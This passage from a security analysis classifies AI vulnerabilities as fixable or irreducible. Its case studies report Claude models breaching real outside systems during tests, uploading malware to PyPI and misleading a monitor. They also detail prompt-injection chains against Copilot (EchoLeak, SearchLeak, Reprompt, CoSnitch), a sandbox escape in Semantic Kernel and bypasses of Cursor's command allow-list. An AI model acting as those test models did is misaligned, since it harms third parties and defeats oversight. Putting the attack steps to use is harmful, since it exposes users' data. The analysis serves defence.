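2. Ask of each event whether the harm would have happened without it. Events that only made the attack likelier or harder to notice go on a separate list.
3. For each necessary event, ask whether a known change would prevent it for every input while the product keeps its function.
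4. Record the change that somebody actually made, what it guarantees, and what an attacker can still do.

The fourth step is often the hardest for a customer, because vendors may announce a fix for a chain without saying which link they changed.

### EchoLeak: an email that Copilot answered with a secret

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving relevant emails, files and chats and adding them to a language model's prompt. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could steal that material by sending one email, without the victim clicking on anything. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the attack got past each of Copilot's defences.

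Microsoft used a classifier to keep injected instructions away from the model. Aim Labs worded the email as a request to the employee and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let it through. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. The email contained instructions to put the most sensitive information Copilot could see in the address of an image.

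Copilot had a filter that removed outside links and images from answers, but only when the model wrote them in the usual form of Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. Markdown also lets a writer put the address on a separate line and refer to it by a label, and the filter missed links and images written that way.

As a further defence, the browser enforced a Content Security Policy, which lists the domains from which a page may load images. The attacker's domain wasn't on the list, but Microsoft Teams addresses were, and one Teams service would fetch any web address it received. The browser therefore sent the request to Teams, which passed the secret on to the attacker's server.

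The email also contained two tricks that belong on the separate list. Aim Labs repeated the instructions under headings about common office topics, such as staff leave, so that Copilot would retrieve the email for many different questions. It also told the reader never to mention the email, which hid the source of the strange answer. Both made the attack more practical, but the theft could have succeeded without them.

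Of the links the attack needed, Copilot's tendency to follow injected instructions is irreducible, and the classifier could only make it rarer. The filter's blind spot and the Teams relay are ordinary defects. The remaining link, which Ravia calls a scope violation, is that text from outside the company could direct the model to confidential text inside it. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) argues that software should never combine the two in one prompt. Enforcing that rule strictly would stop this theft, but it would also prevent Copilot from answering questions that require comparing a supplier's email with an internal contract. Whether this link can be fixed depends on how much of that function customers will give up.

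Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory in June, saying that customers didn't need to act and that it had no evidence of malicious use. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips reference-style links and embedded images from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict external communication in some contexts.

An email can get past a filter that strips links by describing a link in words and leaving the model to write it. A full guarantee for this route therefore requires a check on the model's output or in the browser. Restrictions on external communication are stronger where they apply, because they don't depend on recognising a format.

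The advisory, as quoted in The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025), called the flaw "AI command injection", which is the link in the attack chain that Microsoft couldn't remove. A customer who read that phrase next to the word "fixed" could easily have concluded that Copilot no longer obeyed injected commands.

### SearchLeak: the same exit through a different service

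In June 2026 the security firm Varonis published *SearchLeak*, another way to steal data from Copilot, this time with one click. The attack starts with a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Copilot's search page took whatever text followed `q=` in the address and ran it as a prompt as soon as the page opened. The attacker used that text to make Copilot find an email and put its subject line in the address of an image. Subject lines can be valuable because companies often put login codes in them.

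Microsoft had a guardrail that wrapped Copilot's answers in a code block so that the browser would show any HTML as plain text. But the guardrail ran only when the answer was complete. While the answer was still appearing on the screen, the browser rendered the image tag as HTML and sent the request, which contained the title.

The Content Security Policy would have blocked a direct request to the attacker's server, but it allowed requests to Bing. Bing's search-by-image feature fetches any image URL it receives, so Bing's servers delivered the title to the attacker. A year earlier, Ravia had published the list of allowed domains in the report on EchoLeak, and it already included Bing's.

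Varonis describes the late guardrail and the Bing relay as classic web bugs and the prompt in the link as the part specific to AI. That AI-specific part involves two steps. First, the page submitted a prompt that the user hadn't written, a design flaw with a simple fix, which is to put the text in the search box and wait for the user to press Enter. The model then followed the prompt, but not because it confused roles. The page presented the attacker's text as the user's own request, so even a model that perfectly separated users' instructions from outside data would have had no reason to refuse on that basis.

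Microsoft assigned the chain one identifier, CVE-2026-42824, on June 4, according to The Next Web (2026), and has since patched it. Varonis doesn't identify the link that Microsoft changed. Varonis does show that every link was necessary, so any one repair would have stopped the attack, but the possible repairs offer quite different guarantees:

- If Microsoft now neutralises HTML before it reaches the browser, no image tag in an answer on that page can send data out, whatever the prompt.
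- If Microsoft only stopped Bing from relaying requests, an attacker needs to find another permitted service that fetches addresses.
- If Microsoft only stopped the page from running prompts automatically, an attacker can look for another way to get instructions to Copilot, such as an email.

Microsoft may have made all three changes, but a customer who knows only that the CVE is closed can rely on little more than the published attack failing.

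### Semantic Kernel: from a hotel search to running code

Semantic Kernel is Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents. Microsoft (2026) found two flaws in it that let an attacker use prompt injection to take control of the computer running the agent, and published the causes and repairs in unusual detail.

Researchers built a hotel-finding agent to demonstrate the first vulnerability, CVE-2026-26030. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called a search tool with the city "Paris". The framework inserted that word into a line of Python code, `lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'`, and ran the line to filter the list of hotels. An attacker who could influence the agent's input could make the model pass a "city" that closed the quotation mark and added a command, much as in SQL injection.

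The framework's developers had foreseen this and rejected any code that contained a name from a list of dangerous ones. Microsoft's researchers used names that weren't on the list to reach a function that runs system commands, and a single prompt opened the calculator on the test machine. MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) classes the flaw as code injection, CWE-94, a category that isn't specific to AI.

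Version 1.39.4 of the Python package permits only approved function calls and a short list of harmless constructs, such as comparisons and arithmetic. If those lists are correct, no city name can run a command, however it reached the model. A more thorough design would work like a parameterised query, comparing the city as a plain value and never turning it into code. With either design, an injected instruction can still make the agent search for the wrong city.

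The second flaw, CVE-2026-25592, let an attacker escape a sandbox. Semantic Kernel lets an agent run Python code in an isolated cloud container, and helper functions on the host computer move files in and out. In the .NET version, a developer had accidentally marked the download function as a tool that the model could call, and nothing restricted where the function saved files. An injected prompt could make the agent write a malicious script inside the container and then download it to the host's Windows Startup folder, where it would run the next time the user signed in.

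Microsoft removed the marking in version 1.71.0, so the model can no longer call the function. For developers who call it from their own code, Microsoft added a check that the file goes to a permitted folder. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026) describes a workaround for anyone who couldn't upgrade at once, which was to add a filter that rejects any path not on an approved list.

After the upgrade, a misled model can still write and run an attacker's script inside the container. The file upload function had a similar flaw that let an injected prompt copy sensitive files from the host into the container. Microsoft made the new protections for this function opt-in.

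Microsoft maintains that the model "isn't the issue", because it turned language into tool calls as designed. This is Thacker's argument from the vendor's side, and it correctly identifies where to put the patch, but it is less convincing as an account of the whole risk. These bugs were exploitable because the model passed on a stranger's file path or city name, and it will do the same for the next tool that doesn't validate its input. Microsoft reports finding structurally similar flaws in other companies' agent frameworks, and it advises developers to treat every tool parameter the model can influence as attacker-controlled.

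### Anthropic's test incidents: an open network and a reckless model

The same method works when no attacker is involved. In 2026 Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during four sets of cybersecurity tests. The models had to retrieve hidden text from a fictional company's computers. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

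Anthropic was most concerned by Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, in an attempt to get the fictional company to install it. Fifteen real systems installed it before PyPI removed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security firm's live database.

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) judged the first three incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic (2026) also attributed them to biased reasoning and recklessness, but still believed that properly isolated test environments would have prevented all of them. The two accounts are compatible because an incident can have more than one cause. When each link in the causal chain is sorted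 separately, the open connection is a remediable defect, and the models' conduct is a separate problem that the defect exposed.

Anthropic mainly read the models' actions and stated reasoning. It also replayed altered parts of the incidents, but is less certain of those results because they depend on how the replay is set up. When fresh copies of Mythos 5 saw each tool result on its own, they classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged signs that the systems were real in about 1% of its actions. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped the model in 90% of replays if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% if the model took three more turns first. An unambiguous message that the target was on the public internet always stopped the original upload, although in 22% of those replays the model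 looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The environment had other defects too. The prompts never stated which systems the models were allowed to attack. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its target unreachable, then tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried seven more times and eventually broke into somebody else's machine. When Anthropic replayed a different incident and gave the model a working way to stop, it gave up every time within four turns of losing its target. Repairing a stop command is ordinary engineering, but testers still have to measure how it affects the model's behaviour.

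Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the changes. Cybersecurity tests now run by default in sandboxes without internet access, and testers verify this before each evaluation. Prompts state what is in scope and phrase limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims that might be false. A classifier monitors for escape attempts, blocks them and alerts a person.

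A sealed sandbox protects outsiders whatever the model believes, as long as the seal holds. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown flaw, so Anthropic is also looking for weaknesses in its own sandboxes.

None of this explains or removes the models' tendency to argue themselves into continuing. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cautions that the models acted this way only when they had concluded that the situation was in some way fake, and in the simulation they were right. Anthropic found no single cause in its training data. The record of failed repairs is much shorter than for prompt injection, so calling this tendency irreducible is more provisional. But nobody currently knows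 how to remove it in every situation.

The biased reasoning also weakened a safeguard. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, reviewed the Mythos 5 transcript and flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. When Anthropic hid the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half. A team that counts a monitor as a separate safeguard should check whether the same text can mislead both the monitor and the model.

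### The four cases sorted

For SearchLeak, the guarantees in the table are conditional because Microsoft's patch could have changed any of the links.

| Link | Kind | Reported change | What the change guarantees | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EchoLeak:** Copilot obeys an outsider's email | Irreducible | None that removes it | Nothing | Any outside text can try again |
| Filter misses one form of link | Remediable | Copilot strips that form from incoming content | Copilot receives no ready-made link of that form | Links that the model writes itself |
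| Teams relays the request | Remediable | None described | Nothing known | Any permitted service that fetches addresses |
| **SearchLeak:** page runs a prompt from a link | Remediable | Patch, link unspecified | If changed, a click alone can't start a search | Instructions that arrive another way |
| Browser renders the answer before the guardrail acts | Remediable | Patch, link unspecified | If changed, image tags in answers stay inert | Routes that don't use HTML |
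| Bing relays the request | Remediable | Patch, link unspecified | If changed, Bing can't carry the data | Other relays on the list |
| Copilot searches the mailbox as instructed | Irreducible | None that removes it | Nothing | Any text that Copilot takes for the user's |
| **Semantic Kernel:** model passes an attacker's text to a tool | Irreducible | None | Nothing | Every other tool the model can call |
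| City name becomes code | Remediable | Lists of permitted code | No city name runs a command, if the lists are right | Misleading searches |
| Model can save files on the host | Remediable | Function hidden from the model | The model can't call it | Attacker's code inside the container |
| **Anthropic tests:** open internet connection | Remediable | Sealed and verified sandboxes | No outside contact while the seal holds | Unknown sandbox flaws, and tests that need the internet |
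| Prompt sets no limits | Remediable | Scope stated as orders | The model receives the rule | The model may ignore it |
| Model discounts evidence and presses on | Irreducible so far | Further training and a blocking classifier | Nothing, though harmful actions are rarer | About a third of runs in one simulation |

### How far one broken link protects

These repairs were worth making, even though none of them improved the model's judgement, because breaking any necessary link stops an attack chain. However, an attacker who can replace the broken link can make the chain work again. EchoLeak and SearchLeak needed different entry points and relays, but both relied on Copilot following an attacker's instruction and on a browser loading an image from the answer. Willison (2025), in a post on EchoLeak, wrote that the same basic kind of data theft had already appeared in a dozen products. Later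 Copilot chains have reused the pattern.

A repair can stop more attacks if it breaks a step that many attack chains share. If Copilot's page had loaded no outside images, both attacks would have failed in their published form, whatever the Markdown format, the timing of the guardrail or the behaviour of Teams and Bing, but users would have lost web images in their answers. Even then, an earlier version of EchoLeak would have worked on anyone who clicked a link in the answer, and an agent with permission to send email could have leaked data without an image. Microsoft now advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed when they design systems.

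Thacker makes an exception for products where developers can't prevent the harm by fixing something other than the prompt injection. Suppose a company uses a model to read its security logs and raise an alert when it sees an attack. An intruder gets text into the logs saying that the activity is routine, and the model raises no alert. The intruder needs no image, email or web request, because the wrong judgement is the harm. Thacker thinks the injection should count as the vulnerability here, and he expects developers to reduce it with better prompts, filters and training and then accept the remaining risk. The same applies to a recruiter's CV screener and to any summary a lawyer relies on without opening the email, so his 5% is probably too low for products that customers buy for their judgement. The company could have a person check everything the model dismisses, but it would then be paying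 someone to read the logs again.

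## Criteria for sorting a finding

The company whose log-reading model missed an intruder could repair something, limit the damage, accept the risk or stop using the model for that job. Before recommending one of these, an analyst should write down the security policy that the attack violated and the function that customers need, then split the attack into its necessary links and ask six questions about each.

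1. Which component would have to change? (Published.)
2. Can the team state the fix as a rule that holds for every input, and test it? (Assembled here.)
3. Does the problem survive rewording, another model and a clean rewrite of the surrounding code? (Assembled here, except for the comparison with other models, which is published.)
4. Does a secure way of providing the same function exist? (Published, for a different purpose.)
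5. What function would a complete fix cost? (Published in general terms.)
6. Which security boundary does the attack cross, and whose data or privileges does it affect? (Published.)

The first five answers show whether a link has a fix, and the sixth shows how much is at stake if it doesn't. This report also assembles the order of the questions, the four outcomes and the conditions for changing an outcome.

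### The component and the rule

The question about components comes from NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, which argues that a reported model vulnerability is usually a flaw in the software around the model, tampering with the weights or training data, or a statistical behaviour that all such models share. Developers can patch software and users can replace a tampered file, so the first two kinds of finding can probably be fixed. A finding probably can't be fixed if removing it would require the model itself to behave differently.

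Who is responsible for a weakness gives only a first guess at whether it can be fixed. NVIDIA attributes a misread stop sign to an application that failed to detect or limit hostile inputs. But nobody knows how to write an application that detects all of them, so holding its developer responsible doesn't provide a fix.

Analysts can also overlook a component. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a trial for AI companies whose models find flaws in other people's software, suggests asking what besides a code change could solve the problem and whether the function should have been on by default. The second question would have helped with SearchLeak, where Copilot's page ran a prompt as soon as it opened.

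The team then tries to write the fix as a rule that software can enforce, such as "The mail server delivers nothing from the assistant to an outside address", rather than one it can't, such as "The assistant ignores malicious instructions".

A team can test a rule by replacing the model with a short program that outputs whatever a tester types, then having the tester try to get a message out of the firm. This tests the mail server more severely than any prompt injection, because the tester controls the output completely. The tester still can't try every output, so the team also needs a reason to believe that no message can bypass the check, such as all mail leaving through one server. A change is a mitigation if the best available test of it produces a success rate.

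### Changing one thing at a time

To help locate a weakness, a tester can reword the attack without changing its meaning, try it on another company's model, and consider whether it would still work if a competent programmer rewrote the surrounding code.

If rewriting the code would stop an attack, the attack depended on a mistake in the code. For example, a rewrite would remove Semantic Kernel's city-name flaw, though the model would still pass on an attacker's city name. An attack that works on only one model may depend on something peculiar to that model, such as a planted backdoor. Rewording the attack mainly exposes weak repairs. If the original text fails against a patched product but a paraphrase works, the developer has only blocked some words.

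The tester has to check for the general weakness, not just one example of it. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five recent models about 40,000 programming questions each and checked their answers for software packages that didn't exist. The models invented 2,282 different names, but only 104 of them came up in all five models' answers. A tester who searched another model's answers for one invented name would often not find it, and might wrongly conclude that the weakness was unique to the first model. Yet every model invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages it mentioned. The best model in a similar study of 2024 models had a rate of 3.59%, so two generations of development had brought little progress.

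An analyst can also mistake a remediable flaw for an irreducible one. A flaw may appear in many products only because many programmers made the same error, as with SQL injection. The analyst therefore needs to know whether anyone has built the function securely.

### Alternatives, costs and boundaries

The question of whether a secure alternative exists is adapted from the CVE counting rule on whether a flawed specification can be used securely. To answer it, the analyst can look at competing products, older designs and programs that don't use a model. An alternative counts only if it performs the function the analyst wrote down at the start.

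Most alternatives lose something, and Musser and colleagues advise organisations to weigh a defence against its effect on the system's overall performance. A team can measure that effect by running a sample of real tasks with the fix in place and counting the ones that stop working. *PatchBench* (2026) supports a similar test inside the model. It collects jailbreaks that succeeded against particular models, so that researchers can suppress one and check what else changes around the original prompt. The analyst can report the loss, but the product's owner has to decide whether customers would accept it.

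Microsoft publishes a severity classification for AI systems that addresses the question about boundaries. It rates a prompt injection that steals another user's data as critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything and important if the victim has to click. If the attacker can only influence the output, Microsoft assesses the finding separately as a content issue. It rates model poisoning as critical if the model makes decisions that affect other users and low if only the attacker is affected.

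The scale leaves out some serious harm. A false summary can mislead a lawyer, and a car can drive through a stop sign, without exposing anyone's data or misusing anyone's privileges. An analyst should therefore also record who could lose money or get hurt.

### Four outcomes and a review date

The answers lead to one of four outcomes for the finding as a whole.

| Outcome | When it applies | Evidence that would change it |
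|---|---|---|
| Fix | A known change removes the whole problem for every input, and customers keep the function | Somebody bypasses the change, or it breaks something customers need |
| Fix some links and contain the rest | At least one necessary link has a fix and at least one doesn't | A fix appears for the remaining link, or an attacker finds a way around the repaired one |
| Contain and accept the residual risk | No necessary link has a fix at an acceptable cost, and a named person accepts what remains | A secure alternative appears, the agent gains a new tool or new data, or a stronger attacker succeeds much more often |
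| Withdraw the function | Nobody with the authority to accept the remaining risk is willing to do so | A new limit or design makes the risk acceptable |

Withdrawal can be partial. The law firm could keep its email summaries and remove the assistant's ability to send replies.

A fix that is bypassed may only have been incomplete. The CVE Program lets the organisations that assign CVE numbers treat whatever such a fix leaves open as a new vulnerability, and a more thorough patch may close it. But if several patches fail for different reasons, the team should doubt that patches of that kind can work and look for a limit elsewhere in the system.

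A lower attack success rate is weaker evidence than a new rule. It may lead somebody to accept a risk they had refused, which would move a finding from withdrawal to containment, but it can't move a finding to "fix".

Every outcome except a completed fix needs a review date, because "no known fix" describes what people knew on a particular day. The CVE Program's rules already allow for the opposite change, in which faster computers turn an accepted cryptographic algorithm into a vulnerability. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) proposes reassessing the severity of AI vulnerabilities periodically, because models change as they learn from new data. The same reasoning applies to sorting. Six months is a reasonable default interval, with an earlier review whenever the team changes the model, its tools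 or the data it can access.

### Model files that run code

Many developers share trained models in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions that the computer carries out when it loads the file, so an attacker can include one that runs any command. *DITTO* (2026) calls such formats code-based, in contrast to data-based formats such as safetensors, which restrict a file to a fixed structure.

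The component to change is the file format or the program that loads the file, so that loading a model never runs code from it. Safetensors achieves this by storing only the weights, but some models need more than weights. In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) examined PyTorch's restricted loader, which accepts pickle files but allows only a short list of operations. Of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models, 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that the loader rejected. Their tool analyses the source code of the library that made a model and allows only the operations that library's genuine models need. It loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and blocked all 84 malicious ones, though an attacker might still be able to misuse the permitted operations.

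If a company can convert its models to safetensors, the outcome is "fix". Converting an untrusted file can involve loading it once, so the company should do the conversion in a sandbox. If a company depends on a model that the restricted loader rejects, it has to keep that model in a sandbox permanently, and the outcome is "containment".

The restricted loader has also had flaws. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) describes one that let a model file run commands in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, and OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes another, fixed in version 2.10.0, that let a file corrupt memory. Both are ordinary bugs in a design that could be correct, so they don't change the sorting, but they are a reason to prefer the simpler format where a company has the choice.

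### A model with a backdoor

An attacker who poisons a model's training can plant a trigger, such as a small symbol that makes an image classifier give the attacker's chosen answer. Nobody has a reliable way to remove every such trigger from a model's weights. But the trigger is in only one model, so a company can usually replace that model.

Replacing a backdoored model removes the planted trigger but not the weaknesses that all such models have. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research programme on detecting backdoors, compares planted triggers with image patches that researchers optimised as attacks. The planted triggers almost always worked, while no comparable patch succeeded more than 80% of the time. A clean replacement is therefore safer, but an attacker may still find a patch that fools it.

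The company also has to make sure that the replacement is clean. It can test for the trigger it knows about, but not for every possible one. If the server loads only files that carry the developer's digital signature, nobody can swap the weights after release, but this doesn't help if the developer trained on poisoned data. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) describe a company that trains on financial data from a trusted website, where an attacker has used SQL injection to alter the data. The website can fix the SQL injection and the company can retrain from an earlier copy of the data, but the company will still be exposed to the next compromised source. In such cases, a company can fix some links and contain the rest, for instance by having a person check the model's most consequential decisions.

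### Memorised personal data

Suppose a chatbot reveals a private phone number that appeared in its training data. A filter can block that number, but a user might get around it by asking for the digits in reverse or spelled out as words. The developer can instead delete the number from the data and train a new model from scratch. The new model could produce the number only by chance, by inferring it from other information, or by receiving it in a prompt. A fix therefore exists for one person's number, but it requires a full training run.

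A broader policy, that the model should reveal almost nothing about any single training record, needs a different method. *Differential privacy* adds random noise during training, so that the result would be nearly the same without any one record. In its basic form, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results, the training method M must satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

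The developer chooses ε. At ε = 0.1, one record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%, whatever questions an attacker asks. At ε = 5, one record could make a result 148 times as likely. The guarantee weakens when information is repeated. If the phone number appears in 50 records, ε = 0.1 protects it only as well as ε = 5 would protect a single record. Stronger protection requires more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate.

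This rule covers every input, but a tester can't confirm it by questioning the chatbot, so somebody has to check the training procedure. It also limits the risk without removing it, so the outcome for the broader policy is to contain and accept. Fazelnia and colleagues also list weaker measures, such as rounding the probabilities a model outputs, against attacks that detect whether a record was in the training data.

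A developer who has published the weights has fewer options, because neither retraining the model nor withdrawing the product changes copies that other people have already downloaded.

### A leaked system prompt

Users often persuade a chatbot to repeat its system prompt. Microsoft's severity classification puts this out of scope, whatever the prompt contains. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI, treats the disclosure as a breach of confidentiality that could reveal a company's strategy or methods.

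The disagreement matters less once the analyst sorts what the prompt contains. If it includes a database password, the developer should change the password and store the new one where the model can't read it. No prompt can then make the model reveal the new password, because the model never receives it. Microsoft advises developers to give an AI system and its plugins no access to secrets.

The wording of the instructions is harder to protect because the model has to read them to follow them. A filter that looks for exact copies would miss a translation. For most companies, it is sensible to fix the password problem, assume that users will read the rest, and write nothing there that would cause harm if they did. A company whose instructions contain a valuable trade secret may decide to keep it out of the model.

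### An invented software package

The danger depends on an attacker registering the name the model invented. Churilov found that somebody had registered about 1% of such names within roughly six months. Some of those registrations may have been defensive, but at least one carried malware. Another 23 names the models suggested had previously hosted malware.

Changing the model wouldn't remove the risk, since all five models invented package names. Checking whether a package exists wouldn't remove it either. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names invented by small, locally run models already belonged to lookalike or low-quality packages. An existence check would approve all of those, along with any name an attacker had registered.

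An approved list of packages works against names the model invents, provided that whoever approves additions doesn't simply trust the model. It slows programmers down somewhat whenever they need a new package. The security team therefore fixes the installation step and accepts that the model will sometimes waste a programmer's time with a wrong name.

The list doesn't protect against an approved package that turns malicious. According to Tech Times' *AI Agent Security Hits Its Reckoning* (2026), attackers published two backdoored versions of LiteLLM, a widely used AI library, in March 2026. They were available for about three hours and had nearly 47,000 downloads. This weakness is a separate finding, and approving only specific versions would have kept those two out.

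### An altered road sign

Stickers on a stop sign, or coloured light shone onto it, can fool a car's camera system. A fix would have to change the trained classifier, but nobody can state a rule that covers every alteration and still lets the classifier recognise ordinary dirty or damaged signs. Other classifiers have similar weaknesses.

A car can also learn that it should stop from a map that records the sign's position or from sensors that detect crossing traffic. If the software stops wherever either the map or the camera indicates a stop sign, stickers alone can't make it ignore a sign that is on the map. They can still hide a sign that isn't on the map, such as a temporary one at roadworks. The security team would then either contain the weakness and accept the remaining risk, or withdraw driverless operation from places where the camera is the only safeguard.

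The published criteria fit this case poorly. The CVE Program advises against counting a physical attack as a vulnerability unless the product claims to defend against it. Under Microsoft's classification, the misreading would be a content issue if it exposed no data and gave the attacker no privileges. Neither result means the risk is small, because both sets of criteria were designed for a different kind of harm.

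### Cursor's allow-list

Cursor is a code editor with an agent that can run commands on a programmer's computer. In one mode, the programmer lists commands that the agent may run without asking. *The Agent Security Paradox* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a flaw, CVE-2026-22708, that attackers could exploit even if the list was empty, because Cursor let the agent use certain shell commands without approval. These commands are built into the shell, the program that interprets what people type in a terminal.

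One of these, `export`, changes settings that other programs read. An attacker could inject an instruction that used it to replace the program that displays the output of `git`, a common tool for managing code, with their own. When the programmer later approved the harmless-looking command `git branch`, the attacker's program ran. Other variants needed no approval.

Lisichkin's team reported the flaw in August 2025, and Cursor called it a "systemic issue" the next month. The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026) lists the flaw as fixed in version 2.3. Cursor now asks for approval whenever it can't classify a command.

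One analyst could reasonably choose "fix" because the policy allowed only listed commands to run without approval, a programming mistake broke that policy, and a tester can check that the built-in commands now require approval.

Another team could choose to fix some links and contain the rest, because this was the third bypass in a row. The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-54131* (2025) covers commands hidden inside other commands, a flaw fixed in version 1.3. HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* reports a second flaw in versions from 1.3.4 until 2.0. OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025) describes an overly broad list in a rival product, Claude Code, that let an attacker read a file and send it over the network. On this view, no list of names can make commands safe, because a command's effect depends on the files and settings around it. Lisichkin agrees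 and recommends isolating the agent.

The analysts are judging different policies. A patch can enforce "unlisted commands need approval", but no list of names can enforce "approved commands do only what the programmer expects". A third policy, "the agent can't reach files or servers outside set limits", needs a sandbox. Cursor's *Run Modes* now describes one for shell commands. In Cursor's recommended mode, a command that can't run in the sandbox goes to a classifier, which Cursor acknowledges can make mistakes. The sandbox's default network list also includes GitHub, where anyone can open an account. The second analyst's outcome therefore better describes the product as a whole, though the first analyst is right about the CVE.

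In May 2026, nine months after the original report, Cursor made its mode with the sandbox and classifier the recommended default. A team that had accepted the risk in August 2025 without setting a review date could have missed this better option.

### Where analysts can still disagree

Competent analysts can also disagree about whether anyone promised the boundary that an attack crossed. In 2025, Cursor's *Agent Security* stated that the company didn't consider the allow-list a security control. An analyst who takes that literally could argue that bypassing the list broke no promise. A customer who relied on it would object that a feature for approving commands implies a promise, and CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability includes violations of unwritten policies.

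The sources also disagree about severity. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-22708* scores the Cursor flaw 9.8 with low attack complexity, while Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026) lists a score of 7.2 with high complexity. The scores differ partly because they use different versions of CVSS. An analyst who starts from the higher score is more likely to recommend withdrawal while waiting for a patch.

Other disagreements are about whether a fix's drawbacks are acceptable. The 15.4% of pickle repositories that the restricted loader can't fully handle may be irrelevant to one company and include the only suitable model for another. PyTorch and NVIDIA also disagree about who is responsible for unsafe files. PyTorch's *Security Policy* treats models as programs and doesn't count the danger of running untrusted ones as a PyTorch vulnerability, whereas NVIDIA would assign any CVE to the framework. Both recommend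 safer formats, so their disagreement affects who has to act but not whether a fix exists.

Evidence can also be ambiguous. After a backdoored model is replaced, one analyst may accept the new developer's reputation and signature as sufficient evidence, while another wants to know where the training data came from. Neither can prove that the new model has no trigger. If both write down the policy, the function and the evidence they used, their manager can at least see that they disagree about the supplier, not about how backdoors work.

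## What goes wrong when a finding is sorted wrongly

A security team can sort a finding wrongly in two ways. It can treat an irreducible weakness as a bug and close the ticket when a patch stops the reported attack, or it can excuse a remediable defect as a limit of AI and leave it unfixed. Researchers have published possible examples of both errors, mostly in Microsoft's Copilot products and the code editor Cursor, though several are less clear-cut than the headlines suggested.

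### An irreducible weakness treated as a bug

Suppose a stranger sends an email instructing the law firm's assistant to forward the Ortiz lease to an outside address, and the assistant forwards it. The developer adds a filter that blocks such commands, sends the same email again, sees the attack fail and closes the ticket. But the re-test covers only one wording. Another stranger then writes that Ms Ortiz's new accountant is still waiting for the lease, and the assistant sends it because the filter doesn't catch a request that isn't phrased as a command.

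Closing the ticket also removes the reason to review what the assistant is allowed to do. While the finding is open, somebody may ask whether the assistant needs to email strangers at all. Once the finding is marked as fixed, nobody has to answer that question, and the firm may go on to connect the assistant to its billing system.

Copilot is the best public place to look for this error because researchers have attacked it so often. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version. Like SearchLeak, it began with a click on a genuine Copilot link that ran the prompt after `q=` in its URL.

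Copilot had two safeguards against sending data out this way. It usually refused to fetch a web address without a good reason, and it could strip sensitive data from an address before fetching it. Varonis got past the first safeguard by disguising the request as a puzzle about identifying a bird. The stripping applied only to the first request. When the researchers asked Copilot to make two requests for an address containing "HELLOWORLD1234!", it removed the phrase from the first and sent it in the second. So the attack prompt told Copilot to make every call twice and compare the results.

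The attacker's server could answer each fetch with a new instruction, such as to send the user's location and, later, a summary of their last conversation. Nobody could tell from the original link what the attack would steal. Varonis reported Reprompt on August 31, 2025, according to Red Hot Cyber, and Microsoft released a fix 135 days later, on January 13, 2026.

By then Microsoft already had another report, which Varonis had sent it in December 2025. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes this second one-click attack on Copilot Personal. According to the paper, the `q=` parameter alone only fills in the prompt box, which suggests that Microsoft had changed that part of the page at some point. Adding `autorun=1` to the address made the prompt run anyway.

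The researchers learned about `autorun` from Copilot. They kept asking it why a prompt couldn't run by itself, and in one refusal it named the parameter and listed the protections that supposedly disabled it. A chatbot's description of its own design is weak evidence of what Microsoft had done, but the parameter worked. Copilot then searched the victim's connected Gmail account, put what it found into a web address and fetched that address from the attacker's server. In one test the stolen email contained a password.

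CoSnitch also included a web page with hidden text. When a user asked Copilot to summarise the page, the text made Copilot save an attacker's instruction in its permanent memory, where it affected every later conversation until the user deleted it.

Microsoft patched CoSnitch on August 18, 2026, about eight months after the report. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* couldn't establish what Microsoft had changed and guessed that Copilot now refuses to explain its guardrails. If that were the whole fix, it would be an example of the first error, because anyone who already knew about `autorun` could still use it. TechRadar also wrote that the problem is "not a bug in the code", which may be fair for the questioning technique, but a programmer can stop `autorun=1` in a page's address from making the page run prompts.

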